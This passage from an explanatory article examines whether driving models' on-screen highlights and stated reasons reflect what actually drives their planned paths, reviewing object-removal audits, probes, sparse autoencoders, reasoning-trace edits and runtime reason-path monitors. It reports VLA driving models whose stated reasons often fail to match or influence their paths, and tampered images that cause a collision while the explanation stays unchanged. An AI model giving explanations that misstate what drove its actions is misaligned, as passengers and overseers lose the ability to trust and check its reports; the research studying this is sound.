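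The formula for ρ encodes people's judgement of what should matter to a driver. A car should slow down when a ball rolls out between parked cars, even if the ball will never cross its path, because a child may follow. CADET could give the ball a low ρ and flag this sensible reaction as a fault. Guo and colleagues report a similar error in the artificial scenes, where CADET occasionally flagged a slow, distant vehicle that was about to cut in.

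CADET can also miss a shortcut spread over many objects, none of which has much influence by itself. It flagged about 80 percent of the inserted irrelevant objects and mostly missed those with little influence. The audit of SparseDrive covered single frames from one planner, and the car never drove the resulting plans.

The method is fast because the audit reuses the detection results and reruns only the planning part of the network for each object. All 81 frames took minutes on one graphics card. A car with this kind of planner might be able to choose which objects to highlight this way while driving, if its computer had spare capacity.

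### Erasing a pedestrian from the image

Testers who edit the camera image don't need separate entries. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, erased pedestrians from real recordings and ran six publicly released driving models on the original and edited images. Three were vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take images and produce both text and driving actions.

The software located the pedestrian in each image, cut them out, and filled the gap with plausible background. A separate detector found the pedestrian in every original image but in only 8.5 percent of the edited ones. The researchers also pasted similar patches onto empty road to test whether the editing itself affected the plans. These patches changed the plans 5 to 17 percent as much as removing a pedestrian did.

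The group used 246 scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path. The recorded car was standing still in most of them, so the group also ran the models with the car's speed input set to 4 or 8 metres per second. This gave 787 cases in which a model that couldn't see the pedestrian planned to pass within a metre of them. Restoring the pedestrian shifted the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of these cases (1.9 percent).

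In most of the 787 cases, then, a screen that highlighted the pedestrian as the reason for the car's path would have been unfaithful. A passenger might not suspect this, because a model can avoid hitting people for other reasons. DiffusionDrive, one of the models, rarely hit anyone in these tests, mainly because it planned to drive only about half as far as the human driver had.

The researchers also darkened the images to look like night. In a separate set of nuScenes scenes, erasing the pedestrian moved all six models' plans only 23 to 47 percent as much as darkening did, even though darkening shouldn't have changed the correct plan.

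The 1.9 percent figure is probably not a good estimate for normal driving. The plans covered only 2.5 seconds, and the models never had to carry them out. Changing the speed also made the inputs inconsistent for any model that uses several frames, since the images came from a stationary car while the speed input was that of a moving one. One of the six models had learned to drive entirely in simulation.

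### Making a good edit

Image editing can remove things that have no entry in the car's object list, such as a puddle, but the edit has to be convincing. *SparseWAM* (2026) warns that editing "can fail silently", for example by leaving part of the object visible or altering another vehicle. Its researchers removed vehicles ahead and inserted pedestrians, and two people checked every edited image.

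In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) had five people rate three tools for erasing objects from camera images. The best one averaged 4.61 out of 5, largely because it also removed shadows, reflections and glare. The researchers still had to reject some results, such as one where a vehicle was gone but the red glare of its tail lights remained. For one model, they needed 1,332 outlines to erase 157 objects, because each object could appear in several frames and on more than one camera.

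Even a perfect edit can give the wrong answer if the rest of the input still contains traces of the object. In a typical procedure, used in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), the tester replaces the front camera image, keeps the car's past motion fixed, and reruns the planner. If the car began braking for a pedestrian half a second earlier, the motion data still show braking after the tester erases the pedestrian. The planner therefore continues to brake, and the tester wrongly concludes that the pedestrian didn't matter. To avoid this, the tester has to start erasing the pedestrian at a point before the car first reacted and simulate the drive from there.

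### Auditing the display in a commercial car

To audit a real display, testers would need the exact software version running in the car, including the part that chooses which objects to highlight. They would also need recorded drives with the full sensor data, the car's motion and whatever the software had stored from earlier frames. Before changing anything, they would replay each drive several times to measure how much the plan varies. An object would count as having affected the plan only if changing it shifted the plan by more than that variation.

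They would then choose decisions such as slowing down or changing lanes, remove each nearby object in turn, and remove likely pairs together in case either one is enough. For each decision, this gives a set M of objects that moved the plan, to compare with the set H of objects that the screen highlighted. A natural score for their agreement is the F1 score again, which in this case equals

agreement = 2 × (number of objects in both H and M) / (number in H + number in M)

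On the street with the van, H contains only the pedestrian and M contains only the van, so the score is 0. If the screen highlights the car ahead and a cyclist, but the car ahead and a parked van changed the plan, the score is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5.

The average score could still overstate how well a display shows what drives decisions. On open roads, highlighting whatever is directly ahead will often be right, as attention was in the single-lane scenes. Testers should therefore report results for junctions and crowded streets separately, and compare the display with a simple rule that always highlights the nearest object ahead. They should also count the decisions that no object on the screen explains, since the car may have reacted to something the screen doesn't show, such as a puddle or a road sign.

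Testers of Tesla's current design would have to edit either the video from all eight cameras or the encoder's features. Tesla is well placed to do this because it has a video simulator. But testers would first have to check that the car plans the same way on simulated video as it did on the original recording.

Of the published tests above, CADET comes closest to an audit by a carmaker, because some of its authors work for Geely. But it tested a public research planner and didn't compare the results with any display. The other tests also used research or publicly released models, and none tested the screen of a car on sale.

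A regulator or consumer group could run a smaller test without access to the software. On a closed track, it could drive the same car past a parked van and a dummy pedestrian together, past each alone, and along the empty road, filming the screen and recording the speed each time. If the car slowed from 40 km/h to 25 whenever the van was there, and only then, the van caused the slowing, whatever the screen highlighted. The testers would have to repeat each run several times, and they could try only a few scenes before the next software update.

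## What can be read from the network's internal features?

Removing a pedestrian from a scene can show that the pedestrian affected the car's decision, but a car may also slow for something nobody thought to test, such as a narrow gap or glare on the road. Some researchers therefore study the network's features directly.

Studies of a network's internal features can provide three grades of evidence. The weakest is a correlation between a feature and a concept, such as a feature that is high in most scenes with a pedestrian. Stronger evidence is that a separate program can decode the concept from the features in new scenes. The strongest is that changing the features changes the car's plan. Only this last grade is direct evidence of what drives the car's decisions, because a planner may not use information that its features contain.

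### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether a concept is decodable. Researchers freeze a trained driving network, run it on many scenes, and save the features h from one layer. They then train a simple classifier to recover something they already know about each scene, such as which part of the road a neighbouring car will move to. For each possible answer c, the probe calculates

score_c = w_c · h + b_c

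For each possible answer c, the probe multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds the results and a constant b_c to get a score. It then picks the answer with the highest score. Researchers keep the probe simple because a large network could do much of the computation needed to locate a car, so its success would be weaker evidence that the features already contain the car's location.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) probes three models that receive lists of vehicles and road points instead of camera images. One learned by imitating recorded drivers and another by trial and error in a simulator. The third, SMART, predicts the paths of many vehicles at once. The probes had to identify which of 64 squares around the car, each 12.5 metres wide, a neighbouring vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later.

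A vehicle's current position is a good predictor of where it will be in a second, so the group also trained probes on the raw input for comparison. In the imitation model, probes on the features did better than those on the raw input, but their F1 score stayed below 0.10 for neighbouring vehicles, compared with above 0.50 for the car's own future position. High scores are hard to reach because rarely occupied squares count as much as common ones, but this was equally true for neighbouring vehicles and the car itself.

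The imitation model's earlier layers contained more information about neighbouring vehicles than its later ones. With enough training data, the car's own path over the next second or two was easier to recover from the later layers. A display that drew other vehicles from the later layers would use features closer to the decision, but those features would contain less information about the vehicles.

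Jeon and colleagues also examined simulated drives that ended in collisions. The probes' signal for a vehicle close to the car became strong only in the last second, which the researchers considered too late to avoid the crash. But a model that predicts the danger earlier will often avoid the collision, so those drives are missing from the sample. The result therefore doesn't show how often the models react in time.

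### Correcting a wrong prediction

To find out whether wrong predictions about other vehicles cause wrong plans, the group used the probes in reverse. The weights w_c for a square also give a direction in which to change the features so that the probe favours that square. The researchers added this direction to one vehicle's features in an early layer:

new features = old features + α · w_c

Here α sets the strength of the change. The researchers averaged the directions for several future times, then used another probe to read the car's own plan from a later layer. In some scenes they moved a neighbour's predicted path into the car's way, and in others they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one.

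The plan changed as intended in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the trial-and-error model, and 40 of 64 for SMART. Corrections of wrong predictions worked in 8 of 16, 5 of 5, and 7 of 13 cases, respectively. So wrong predictions about other vehicles can lead to errors in the car's plan, but they don't reliably do so. The imitation model changed its route in 20 of the 23 cases where it should have, but sped up in only 4 of 15.

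These results concern the plan that the second probe recovered. The researchers didn't let the altered networks drive, and a probe's reading can change without a matching change in the steering.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the concepts that researchers choose and have labels for, while a sparse autoencoder looks for patterns in the features without labels. It also addresses the problem that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes single neurons hard to interpret. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, explain that networks often learn more concepts than a layer has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons.

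For example, suppose a layer has only two numbers and stores three concepts as directions:

van = (1, 0)

pedestrian = (−0.5, 0.87)

red light = (−0.5, −0.87)

If the first number is −0.5, there could be a pedestrian or a red light. A sparse autoencoder can separate the two by giving each concept its own unit. It calculates the units' activity z from the layer's features x:

z = ReLU(TopK(W x, k))

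W is a table of learned weights with one row for each unit, so W x gives every unit a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero. ReLU then sets any remaining negative score to zero. A second table, D, turns the few active units back into an approximation of the original features:

x̂ = D z

Training adjusts W and D to bring x̂ as close as possible to x. Because only a few units can be active at once, the match is closer if each unit stands for something that often occurs as a whole.

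Suppose W and D have learned the three directions in the example, and k is 1. A pedestrian alone scores −0.5 for van, 1 for pedestrian and −0.5 for red light. Only the pedestrian unit stays active, and D reproduces the original features. When a van and a pedestrian appear together, x is (0.5, 0.87), and the van and pedestrian units both score 0.5. The autoencoder can keep only one, so anyone reading the units would miss either the van or the pedestrian. Real autoencoders avoid some of these losses by keeping dozens of units active.

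Training produces units without names. Researchers usually name them afterwards by looking at the scenes in which each unit is most active.

### A planner with one camera

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* applies this method to a small planner that its researchers built. The planner receives one front camera image, four seconds of the car's past motion, and a command to go straight, left or right. It combines these inputs into 384 numbers, uses them to propose 50 paths, and picks the one it scores best. The autoencoder turns the 384 numbers into 384 units, with at most 24 active at a time.

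Many of the units formed four groups whose members tended to be active together. The groups corresponded to slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. The researchers could recover the driving command in 98.3 percent of scenes by checking which group was most active.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the planner had received the command and the car's motion as inputs. The researchers also ran the planner on 9,000 images, combining each with different commands and motion histories. The image alone accounted for 14.3 percent of the variation in the units, and its interaction with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5 percent. The remaining variation, about two-thirds of the total, did not depend on the image.

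The researchers next edited the images, for example by turning green lights red or adding stop signs and pedestrians. In one scene, a red light strongly changed a few units, and the planner stopped the car instead of driving on. To test whether such units affected braking, the researchers turned them up one at a time and reran the planner. If a unit becomes more active when a light turns red, turning it up should make the car brake harder.

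The effect on braking went in the expected direction in 61 percent of cases, where guessing would give about 50 percent. The correlation between a unit's response to the edit and its effect on braking was only 0.172, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so a unit's response to a red light was a poor guide to its effect on braking. The systematic tests only turned units up, so they don't show whether turning them down would reduce braking.

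Some units had a consistent effect. For example, turning up unit 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes where it was most active. But this unit belonged to the group for fast straight driving, so someone naming it from that group's scenes would probably not have guessed that it increases braking.

The researchers also used the units to help the planner choose among its 50 paths. This reduced the average distance between the chosen path and the human driver's by 3.44 percent, or about 5 centimetres. The same add-on reduced it by 2.74 percent when it used the original 384 numbers, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the autoencoder. All of these tests were open-loop.

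### Turning off three units

Motzkus and Bernhard studied GTRS and iPad, two planners that score candidate paths. GTRS has separate outputs for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and making progress. The researchers placed an autoencoder with 256 units just before these outputs and kept 64 units active for each path.

Several units responded to a car ahead, and their responses varied with its distance, type and colour. Another unit responded to yellow road markings at left turns. In one scene, this unit was highly active because a left turn was possible, but it counted against the straight path the planner chose. A screen showing the most active units would have included the markings without showing that they counted against the chosen path.

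The researchers measured a unit's influence by replacing its value with its average and recalculating the scores. Units for a car ahead affected every output, including the one for traffic lights. The researchers think the planner had learned to associate a close car in front with a nearby junction or traffic light. In the planner iPad, removing the rear camera's image didn't change the units at all. If a car with this planner displayed a van approaching from behind, the screen would show something the planner had not used.

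The researchers also set three units in the GTRS planner to zero in every scene. The planner's score on an extended version of NAVSIM's scale, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.496 to 0.593. It drove more cautiously, as its score for staying on the road rose from 0.746 to 0.875 while its score for progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538.

This is good evidence that the three units influenced the plan, but it is harder to tell how unusual they were. The planner scored 0.524 without the autoencoder. The autoencoder reproduced 99.5 percent of the variation in the features, but inserting it lowered the score to 0.496. With a larger autoencoder that reconstructed the features slightly less well, the planner scored 0.552 with no units turned off. The improvement from turning off the three units was bigger than either of these changes, but Motzkus and Bernhard didn't compare it with turning off three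 other units. They also didn't identify what the three units represented, so a screen could not have shown them to a driver as reasons.

### Looking inside driving world models

*Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies three networks that both predict a street scene and plan the car's path. These networks compute separate features for each patch of an image. A road covers many patches, but an ordinary sparse autoencoder processes each patch separately. It also gives each unit only one direction, although a car can look different from different angles.

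The group's method combines directions into blocks of four, and each block can contribute to neighbouring patches. It keeps 64 of 1,024 blocks per patch, checks the reconstruction for errors, and corrects its choice of blocks once. It recovered 75.5 percent of the variation in the features, compared with 68.0 percent for an ordinary autoencoder. But its 64 blocks contain 256 numbers, while the ordinary autoencoder had only 64. A simpler block method without links between patches recovered 75.1 percent, so the links added little to the average reconstruction.

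The researchers tested what the blocks responded to on 300 street images that software had labelled using maps and object detectors. In a version trained on 800 scenes, the best single block for roads matched the labelled area with an average F1 of 0.65. The best block for cars scored 0.32, and the best for traffic lights scored 0.05. A display drawn from these single blocks would have been much less accurate than one from an ordinary object detector.

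The group then took 16 simulated crashes and searched for changes to the blocks that would prevent them. They tested each change in three runs with different random noise. Eleven of the changes avoided an at-fault collision in all three runs, but only six also passed every check on driving quality in all three.

When one car was about to crash into a box truck, the researchers changed a block of features that responds to the backs of cars, and the car slowed down and avoided the truck. Three random changes to the same block did not prevent the crash, so the direction of the change mattered. But the researchers had chosen a direction that would slow the car, and the change was about ten times as large as the original features. It also worked when applied outside the part of the image that contained the truck. The plan was clearly sensitive to this block, but that is weak evidence that the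 car would have crashed because it had misjudged the truck.

### Would a world model's picture be faithful?

In one of the three networks, DriveLaW, each layer of the planner uses features from the matching layer of the video generator. In Tesla's design, the driving model and the picture generator share only the encoder. A picture from DriveLaW's generator could therefore be more closely linked to the plan than Reality View is.

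Tao and colleagues changed features on their way to the planner and measured the resulting path, but they didn't test whether a generated picture would also change. A tester could remove a block for parked vans before the features reach either the planner or the picture. If the van disappeared from the screen and the car no longer slowed, the planner and the picture would have used the same information. If the car still slowed after the van disappeared, the planner would not have needed the information that put the van on the screen.

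Another of the networks, SimWAM, plans without generating any future video. So a world model's picture can be an optional extra.

### How strong is the evidence?

Each study changed features and found some effect on a plan, but the studies measured that effect differently. The table also shows where the features' names or labels came from, because a wrong label could lead to a false explanation even when the feature does influence the plan.

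| Study | Evidence that changing features affects the plan | Variation reconstructed | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | A second probe's reading of the plan changed | No reconstruction | Recorded positions, and scenes the researchers labelled |
| *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* | Planned braking changed in open-loop tests | Not reported | Commands, motion data and edited images |
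| Motzkus and Bernhard | Simulated driving scores changed | 99.5 percent | People looking at the most active scenes |
| Tao and colleagues | Some simulated crashes no longer happened | 75.5 percent | Maps and automatic detectors |

The concepts that were easiest to interpret often had weaker evidence of influence on driving. The groups for left and right turns correlated almost perfectly with the driving command, but that doesn't show that they influenced the driving. The three GTRS units had a large effect on driving but no clear meaning. A useful display would need units that people can understand and that change the plan.

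### Showing the units that moved the plan

If a carmaker had such units, the car could replace each active unit with its average value while driving, rerun the final part of the planner, and keep the units whose replacement changed the plan by more than a fixed margin. The screen would then highlight the parts of the street that those units responded to. On the street with the van, it could highlight the narrow gap. CADET, the audit that removes detected objects, can't test the gap because there is no entry for it to delete.

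For the planner with one camera, this would take up to 24 reruns of a small part of the network, and larger models would need more. Motzkus and Bernhard considered it infeasible to remove every unit separately and rerun the whole network, so they used gradients to choose the most promising units first. Training also takes a lot of storage. Tao and colleagues' larger dataset of saved features took up 3.8 terabytes, although it covered only three layers of each network.

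The screen would also need to label each unit correctly. If a unit responds to both pedestrians and upright signs, labelling it "pedestrian" could give the driver a false reason even when it is the right unit to show. The reason may also be in the part of the features that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, in which case no unit on the screen would represent it.

The units may also change. An autoencoder starts training from random numbers, so a second run could divide the same features differently. None of the four studies measured how often the same units reappear. Motzkus and Bernhard found that larger autoencoders tended to spread information about the car's own motion across more units. After each software update, a carmaker would have to check the old units and perhaps train and name new ones, because the meaning of a highlight could otherwise change.

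It is also unclear how well these methods would work on a commercial car. The imitation and trial-and-error models that Jeon and colleagues probed had 1.4 million and 1.2 million parameters, while Tesla's driving model has about 3 billion. Tao and colleagues studied deeper networks, with 28 or 30 layers, but their best method left about a quarter of the variation in the features unexplained.

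## Are the car's explanations in words more faithful than its pictures?

A screen can show a driver which internal features influenced the car's plan only if someone has first named those features correctly. Some driving models seem to avoid this step by producing a reason in ordinary language along with the path. Waymo already shows riders short reasons on the screen, and Elluswamy has said that engineers can prompt Tesla's driving model for plain-language explanations. Tests on research models suggest that such explanations often have little effect on what the car does, although the right training can change that.

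### How Alpamayo-R1 produces a reason and a path

Most of these tests use NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which are vision-language-action models (VLAs). The company describes the design in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). A language model receives images from several cameras, taken at several moments, and a record of the car's recent motion. It then generates a reasoning trace, usually a single sentence that names a decision and its cause. A separate decoder then generates the path as 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. In road tests, the whole process took 99 milliseconds.

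NVIDIA trains the model to produce the reason before the path, with each part depending on everything before it:

p(reason, path | scene) = p(reason | scene) · p(path | reason, scene)

The last term contains both the reason and the scene, so the words Alpamayo generates can affect the path its decoder produces. But the decoder can also ignore the reason if the images and the car's motion give it all the information it needs. In Tesla's design, by contrast, the generated picture can't affect the path, because the driving model never receives it.

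The model learns to give reasons from labelled recordings. Human drivers don't usually record why they braked, so someone has to infer the reason from the video afterwards. BDD-X, a 2018 collection, contains explanations that people wrote for recorded driving. A person labelling a video of the street with the van might write that the driver slowed for the pedestrian, even if the driver slowed because of the narrow gap.

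NVIDIA found other faults in later collections. Some labels gave superficial reasons, such as "sunny weather". Others were made with the whole clip in view, so they referred to events that happened after the driver acted. NVIDIA's own labels link each reason to a specific decision and to evidence from before it. But even a careful label is an observer's guess about why a human driver acted. A network that reproduces such labels well has learned to give the reasons an observer would give, which may differ from what determines its own path.

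### A true sentence that changes nothing

A sentence can be true of the scene and agree with the car's path without affecting the path. Suppose the car again has the simple planner that slows for the van and gives the pedestrian no weight. A text generator uses the same features as the planner and produces "slow down for the pedestrian" whenever they show one. With both the van and a pedestrian on the street, the sentence is true, and it agrees with the path because the car slows to 25 km/h. But if a tester replaces the sentence with "keep speed, the road is clear" and leaves the images unchanged, the car still slows to 25 km/h.

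A passenger can tell whether the car's explanation is true and matches the path the car takes, but the only way to find out whether the explanation influences the path is to change the explanation and see whether the path changes.

A sentence can also name the right cause without influencing how the car drives. If the planner slowed for the pedestrian and a separate text generator reported this correctly, the explanation would be faithful. But nothing in that design would ensure that the explanations keep matching the planner's reasons, and they could stop matching after the next software update.

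### Editing the words

Manalu and colleagues edited reasoning traces that four VLAs (Alpamayo-R1, its successor Alpamayo-1.5, AutoVLA and ORION) had generated, then had each model plan again from the same images and motion data. In some runs they deleted the text or replaced it with a string of dots of the same length. In others they changed the stated decision by rewriting it with a language model, negating it with a fixed template, or substituting a decision from another scene. For example, they changed "nudge left" around a stopped truck to "nudge right".

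A model may react slightly to any new wording, even if the meaning is the same. The researchers therefore also reworded each reason without changing its meaning, and subtracted the result:

effect of an edit = shift in path after the edit − shift in path after rewording

The shift is the average distance between matching points on the old and new paths. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the results in metres. DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV are collections of recorded drives.

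| Model and recordings | Deleted | Dots | Rewritten | Negated | From another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 0.022 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 0.112 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 0.070 | 3.24 |
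| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 0.475 | 3.28 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, having normal text mattered more than its content. Deleting the text or replacing it with dots had, on average, 15.65 percent of the effect of blanking the cameras, while changing the stated decision had 3.26 percent. Rewriting ORION's decision moved the path no more than harmless rewording did.

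All three changes to the decision stated in Alpamayo-1.5's text moved the car's path, by 14 to 19 percent as much as blanking the cameras did. But deleting the text moved the path hardly more than rewording it without changing its meaning. This is probably because the text normally repeats what the model already gets from the images, so the path stays almost the same without it, while a false sentence can still change the path. A tester who had only deleted the text would have missed this influence.

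Blanking the cameras is a demanding comparison because it removes the whole view of the road. Changing Alpamayo-1.5's written decision moved the end of its path about 2 metres more than merely rewording it did, which could matter beside a parked car. But at 40 km/h, a planner that followed a change from "keep speed" to "stop" would end its path tens of metres earlier. The text seems to shift this model's path slightly without determining it.

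*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) summarises VLADriveBench, a simulator study that reached a similar conclusion using a different method. The study found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning influences its actions, while ORION's accompanies its actions without influencing them.

### Erasing the object that the reason names

Manalu and colleagues also tested three of the models on edited images. They erased the object named in a model's reason and had the model generate a new reason and path. None of the new reasons implied that the erased object was still there, which is good evidence that the text responds to the scene.

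The path didn't always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's original explanation was that it was nudging right because of a stopped truck. With the edited images, the explanation changed to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same.

The researchers then compared each model's stated reason with its path on unedited images, using every scene where the reason included a move to the left or right. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about as often as expected by chance.

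The Alpamayo figures probably exaggerate the problem. The researchers judged direction by whether the path ended to the left or right of the car's original heading, but on a bend a car can move left within its lane while the road carries it to the right. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the text said to nudge left around a bin. The path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the original heading, but it matched the text, because the car had moved from 0.96 metres right of the curving lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it. Small nudges like this are easy to misjudge. A bend would have reversed the result less often for AutoVLA, because its left and right paths ended about 7 metres apart.

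### One sentence for 6 and 117 km/h

Even when words and path agree, the words may not specify most of the path. In *Say the Same, Act Differently*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model predict, from each of Alpamayo's reasons alone, whether the planned path would bring the car to a stop within 6.4 seconds. The model was right for 84.3 percent of 1,181 clips, but always predicting "no stop" would have been right for 75.5 percent, because 24.5 percent of the plans ended in a stop.

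The model used only 258 different sentences for the 1,181 clips. In 36.9 percent of the clips, the same sentence appeared in another clip with the opposite outcome. The most common sentence, about keeping distance to the vehicle ahead, appeared in 245 clips. In those clips, the car planned to travel anywhere from 10 to 208 metres in 6.4 seconds, at average speeds of 6 to 117 km/h.

A supervisor who reads "keep distance to the lead vehicle" learns roughly what kind of driving to expect, but not whether the car will brake hard enough. Feng and colleagues showed that tampering with the camera images can turn a safe plan into one that leads to a collision, while the sentence doesn't change. The sentence and the path come from the same internal features, but many different sets of features can produce the same sentence.

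### When fog changes both the words and the path

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, found what looks like a much closer link. They ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded scenes, first with clean images and then with eight disturbances: four strengths of random noise, two levels of artificial fog, darkening and brightening. They fixed the model's random choices, so any change in its output came from the disturbed images.

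When the text stayed exactly the same, the path deviated by 4.1 metres on average. When the text changed by even one word, it deviated by 21.8 metres, or 5.3 times as much. These figures combine the gaps at all 64 points of the path:

deviation = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²)

A gap of about 2.7 metres at every point would give 21.8, and one of about half a metre would give 4.1. The difference is still large, but the car didn't typically end up 22 metres from its original path.

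This result doesn't prove that the text caused the path to change, as the simple planner shows. Suppose thick fog hides both the van and the pedestrian. The text changes to "keep lane, the road is clear", and the planned speed rises from 25 to 40 km/h. In light fog that hides nothing, neither changes. Over many scenes, a tester would find a strong correlation between changed words and changed paths, although the planner never uses the text.

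Priyadershi and Frtunikj found a correlation of 0.99 between the average changes in text and path across the eight disturbances, but only 0.53 within individual scenes. Strong noise affects most of what a network computes from an image, so it could produce the 0.99 correlation by changing both the text and the path, even if the text had no influence on the path. To test for that influence, a tester has to change the text while leaving the images alone, as Manalu and colleagues did. Their edits had much smaller effects on the same model.

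The text could still serve as a warning even if it doesn't cause the plan. If the text changes when the images get slightly worse, the plan has probably changed too, and the car could slow down or alert the driver. Some of these warnings would be unnecessary, since darkening the images changed 39 percent of the texts but raised the average distance from the human driver's path by only 0.05 metres. A car in fog also has no clear image of the same moment for comparison, so it would have to alter its own images further and check whether the text stayed the same.

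Priyadershi and Frtunikj also ran the model with the text switched off. On average, its path error was 11.8 percent lower with the text on. This suggests that generating a reason helps the model drive, but the reason's content may not be what helps. In the editing test, deleting Alpamayo-R1's text moved the path by 0.219 metres more than rewording it did, while replacing the text with dots moved the path by only 0.027 metres more than rewording. Part of the benefit may come from having text of the usual length in the usual place. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that they would need to test dummy text of the same length to rule this out.

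### Rewarding agreement during training

NVIDIA tries to make the model's stated reason agree with its path by using reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model tries out responses, and the ones that earn a high reward become more likely. Part of the reward is for agreement between the reason and the path. NVIDIA reports that this training improved agreement by 37 percent.

Alpamayo-1.5 received this reinforcement learning, but the public version of Alpamayo-R1 didn't. According to Manalu and colleagues, the two otherwise share a design. Negating the stated decision had about 3 percent of the effect of blanking the cameras in Alpamayo-R1, and 18 percent in Alpamayo-1.5. The training may thus have increased the words' influence as well as improving agreement. But it rewarded several things at once, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the reward for agreement caused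 the increase.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, examined whether better driving comes with better reasons. An annotator compared the reasons Alpamayo gave before and after reinforcement learning in 200 scenes. The paths often improved even where the reasons stayed the same or got worse, so training evidently improved the paths in ways that didn't depend on the text.

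The group then trained a second model, called Pinocchio, to check a driving model's reasoning step by step. The driving model first describes the scene, then justifies a manoeuvre, names it, and produces a path. Pinocchio checks whether the description fits the image, whether each later step fits the one before it, and whether the path also fits the justification. The results of these checks became part of the reward, along with the accuracy of the path.

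On about 20,000 German driving scenes, 61.4 percent of the Pinocchio-trained model's responses passed all these checks, compared with 43.4 percent when training rewarded mainly path accuracy. Its average path error was slightly higher, at 4.32 metres instead of 4.17. With a rival method, which rewarded reasons that resembled expert reasons, 57.5 percent of responses passed. The Pinocchio-trained model scored higher than this rival because its paths agreed with its words more often, although its scene descriptions were correct less often (69.2 against 76.9 percent).

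The researchers also inserted dangers such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 images. The Pinocchio-trained model responded properly in both words and path in 7.6 percent of cases, compared with 4.6 percent for Alpamayo-1.5. The researchers describe this as 1.6 times better, but the difference is about five images versus three. Google's Gemini model both supplied the labels for training Pinocchio and scored the results, so anything it tends to miss could have affected both.

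Foutter and colleagues say their checks can show that an explanation is unfaithful, but not that it is faithful. A path that comes from the stated reasoning will agree with it, so a mismatch means the path was produced some other way. But a model can also pass every check without using its stated reasoning to compute the path, as on the street with the van.

A wrong decision can also earn part of this reward. If the text wrongly gives a clear road as the reason to speed up, a path that speeds up still agrees with the text. The check against the image should catch the mistake, but it was one of Pinocchio's weaker checks, with an accuracy of 81 percent. The reward for path accuracy gives some further protection, because speeding up would take the car away from the human driver's path.

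### Checking each plan as the car drives

Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and look for disagreement between its stated reasons and its path while the car drives. Yu and colleagues tested this on 150 pairs of reasons and paths from Alpamayo 1.5, collected in a simulator built from real drives. They chose the scenes for variety, so their percentages don't describe ordinary traffic.

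People first checked the reasons without seeing the paths. They rejected 50 of the 150, mostly because the reason didn't match the scene. In one case, the vehicle described as ahead in the car's lane was in the next lane. They accepted 61 of the 75 reasons for keeping the lane, but only 16 of the 42 reasons for changing lanes.

People judged that 26 of the 100 paths with acceptable reasons didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched their reasons. A mismatch between reason and path is therefore a sign of danger, though it doesn't show whether the words influenced the path.

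The automatic monitor passes the reason and the path to a language model, which scores how well they agree. Also giving the model the car's position relative to its lane reduced the confusion about bends. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the monitor found 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms. It flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe plans, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones, because many mismatches were harmless.

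Speed is another obstacle. The car makes a new plan ten times a second, but one large language model took 3.75 seconds per check. A faster model that outputs only probabilities took about a tenth of a second, but nearly half of its alarms were false. When another judge raised an alarm only after two mismatches in a row, the share of its alarms that were correct rose from 58 to 88 percent, but the share of mismatches it caught fell from 88 to 60 percent.

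The monitor also depends on the stated decision being right. In one scene, the stated decision was to nudge left and overtake while another car was coming the other way. A path that overtook would pass the check, and a path that sensibly stayed in its lane would set off the alarm. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by having people remove the bad reasons first. A car would need to do this automatically.

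### Making the stated decision binding

Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, try to make the words determine the path. They started from MindDrive, a VLA that outputs a decision about speed in words and uses it to choose one of seven candidate paths. The choice has little effect because the candidates are similar. In 86 percent of the recorded frames they examined, all seven candidates matched the same decision. In one simulated drive, MindDrive's stated decision was to maintain speed, but its planned path had the car accelerate, and the car hit a pedestrian.

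Commit2Drive's decision is to stop, slow down, keep its speed or accelerate, together with a target such as the speed to reach. A fixed rule works out which decision any path carries out, from the current speed v₀ and the speed v at the end of the path, in metres per second:

- stop, if v is below 0.5
- slow down, if v is more than 1 below v₀
- accelerate, if v is more than 1 above v₀
- keep speed, otherwise

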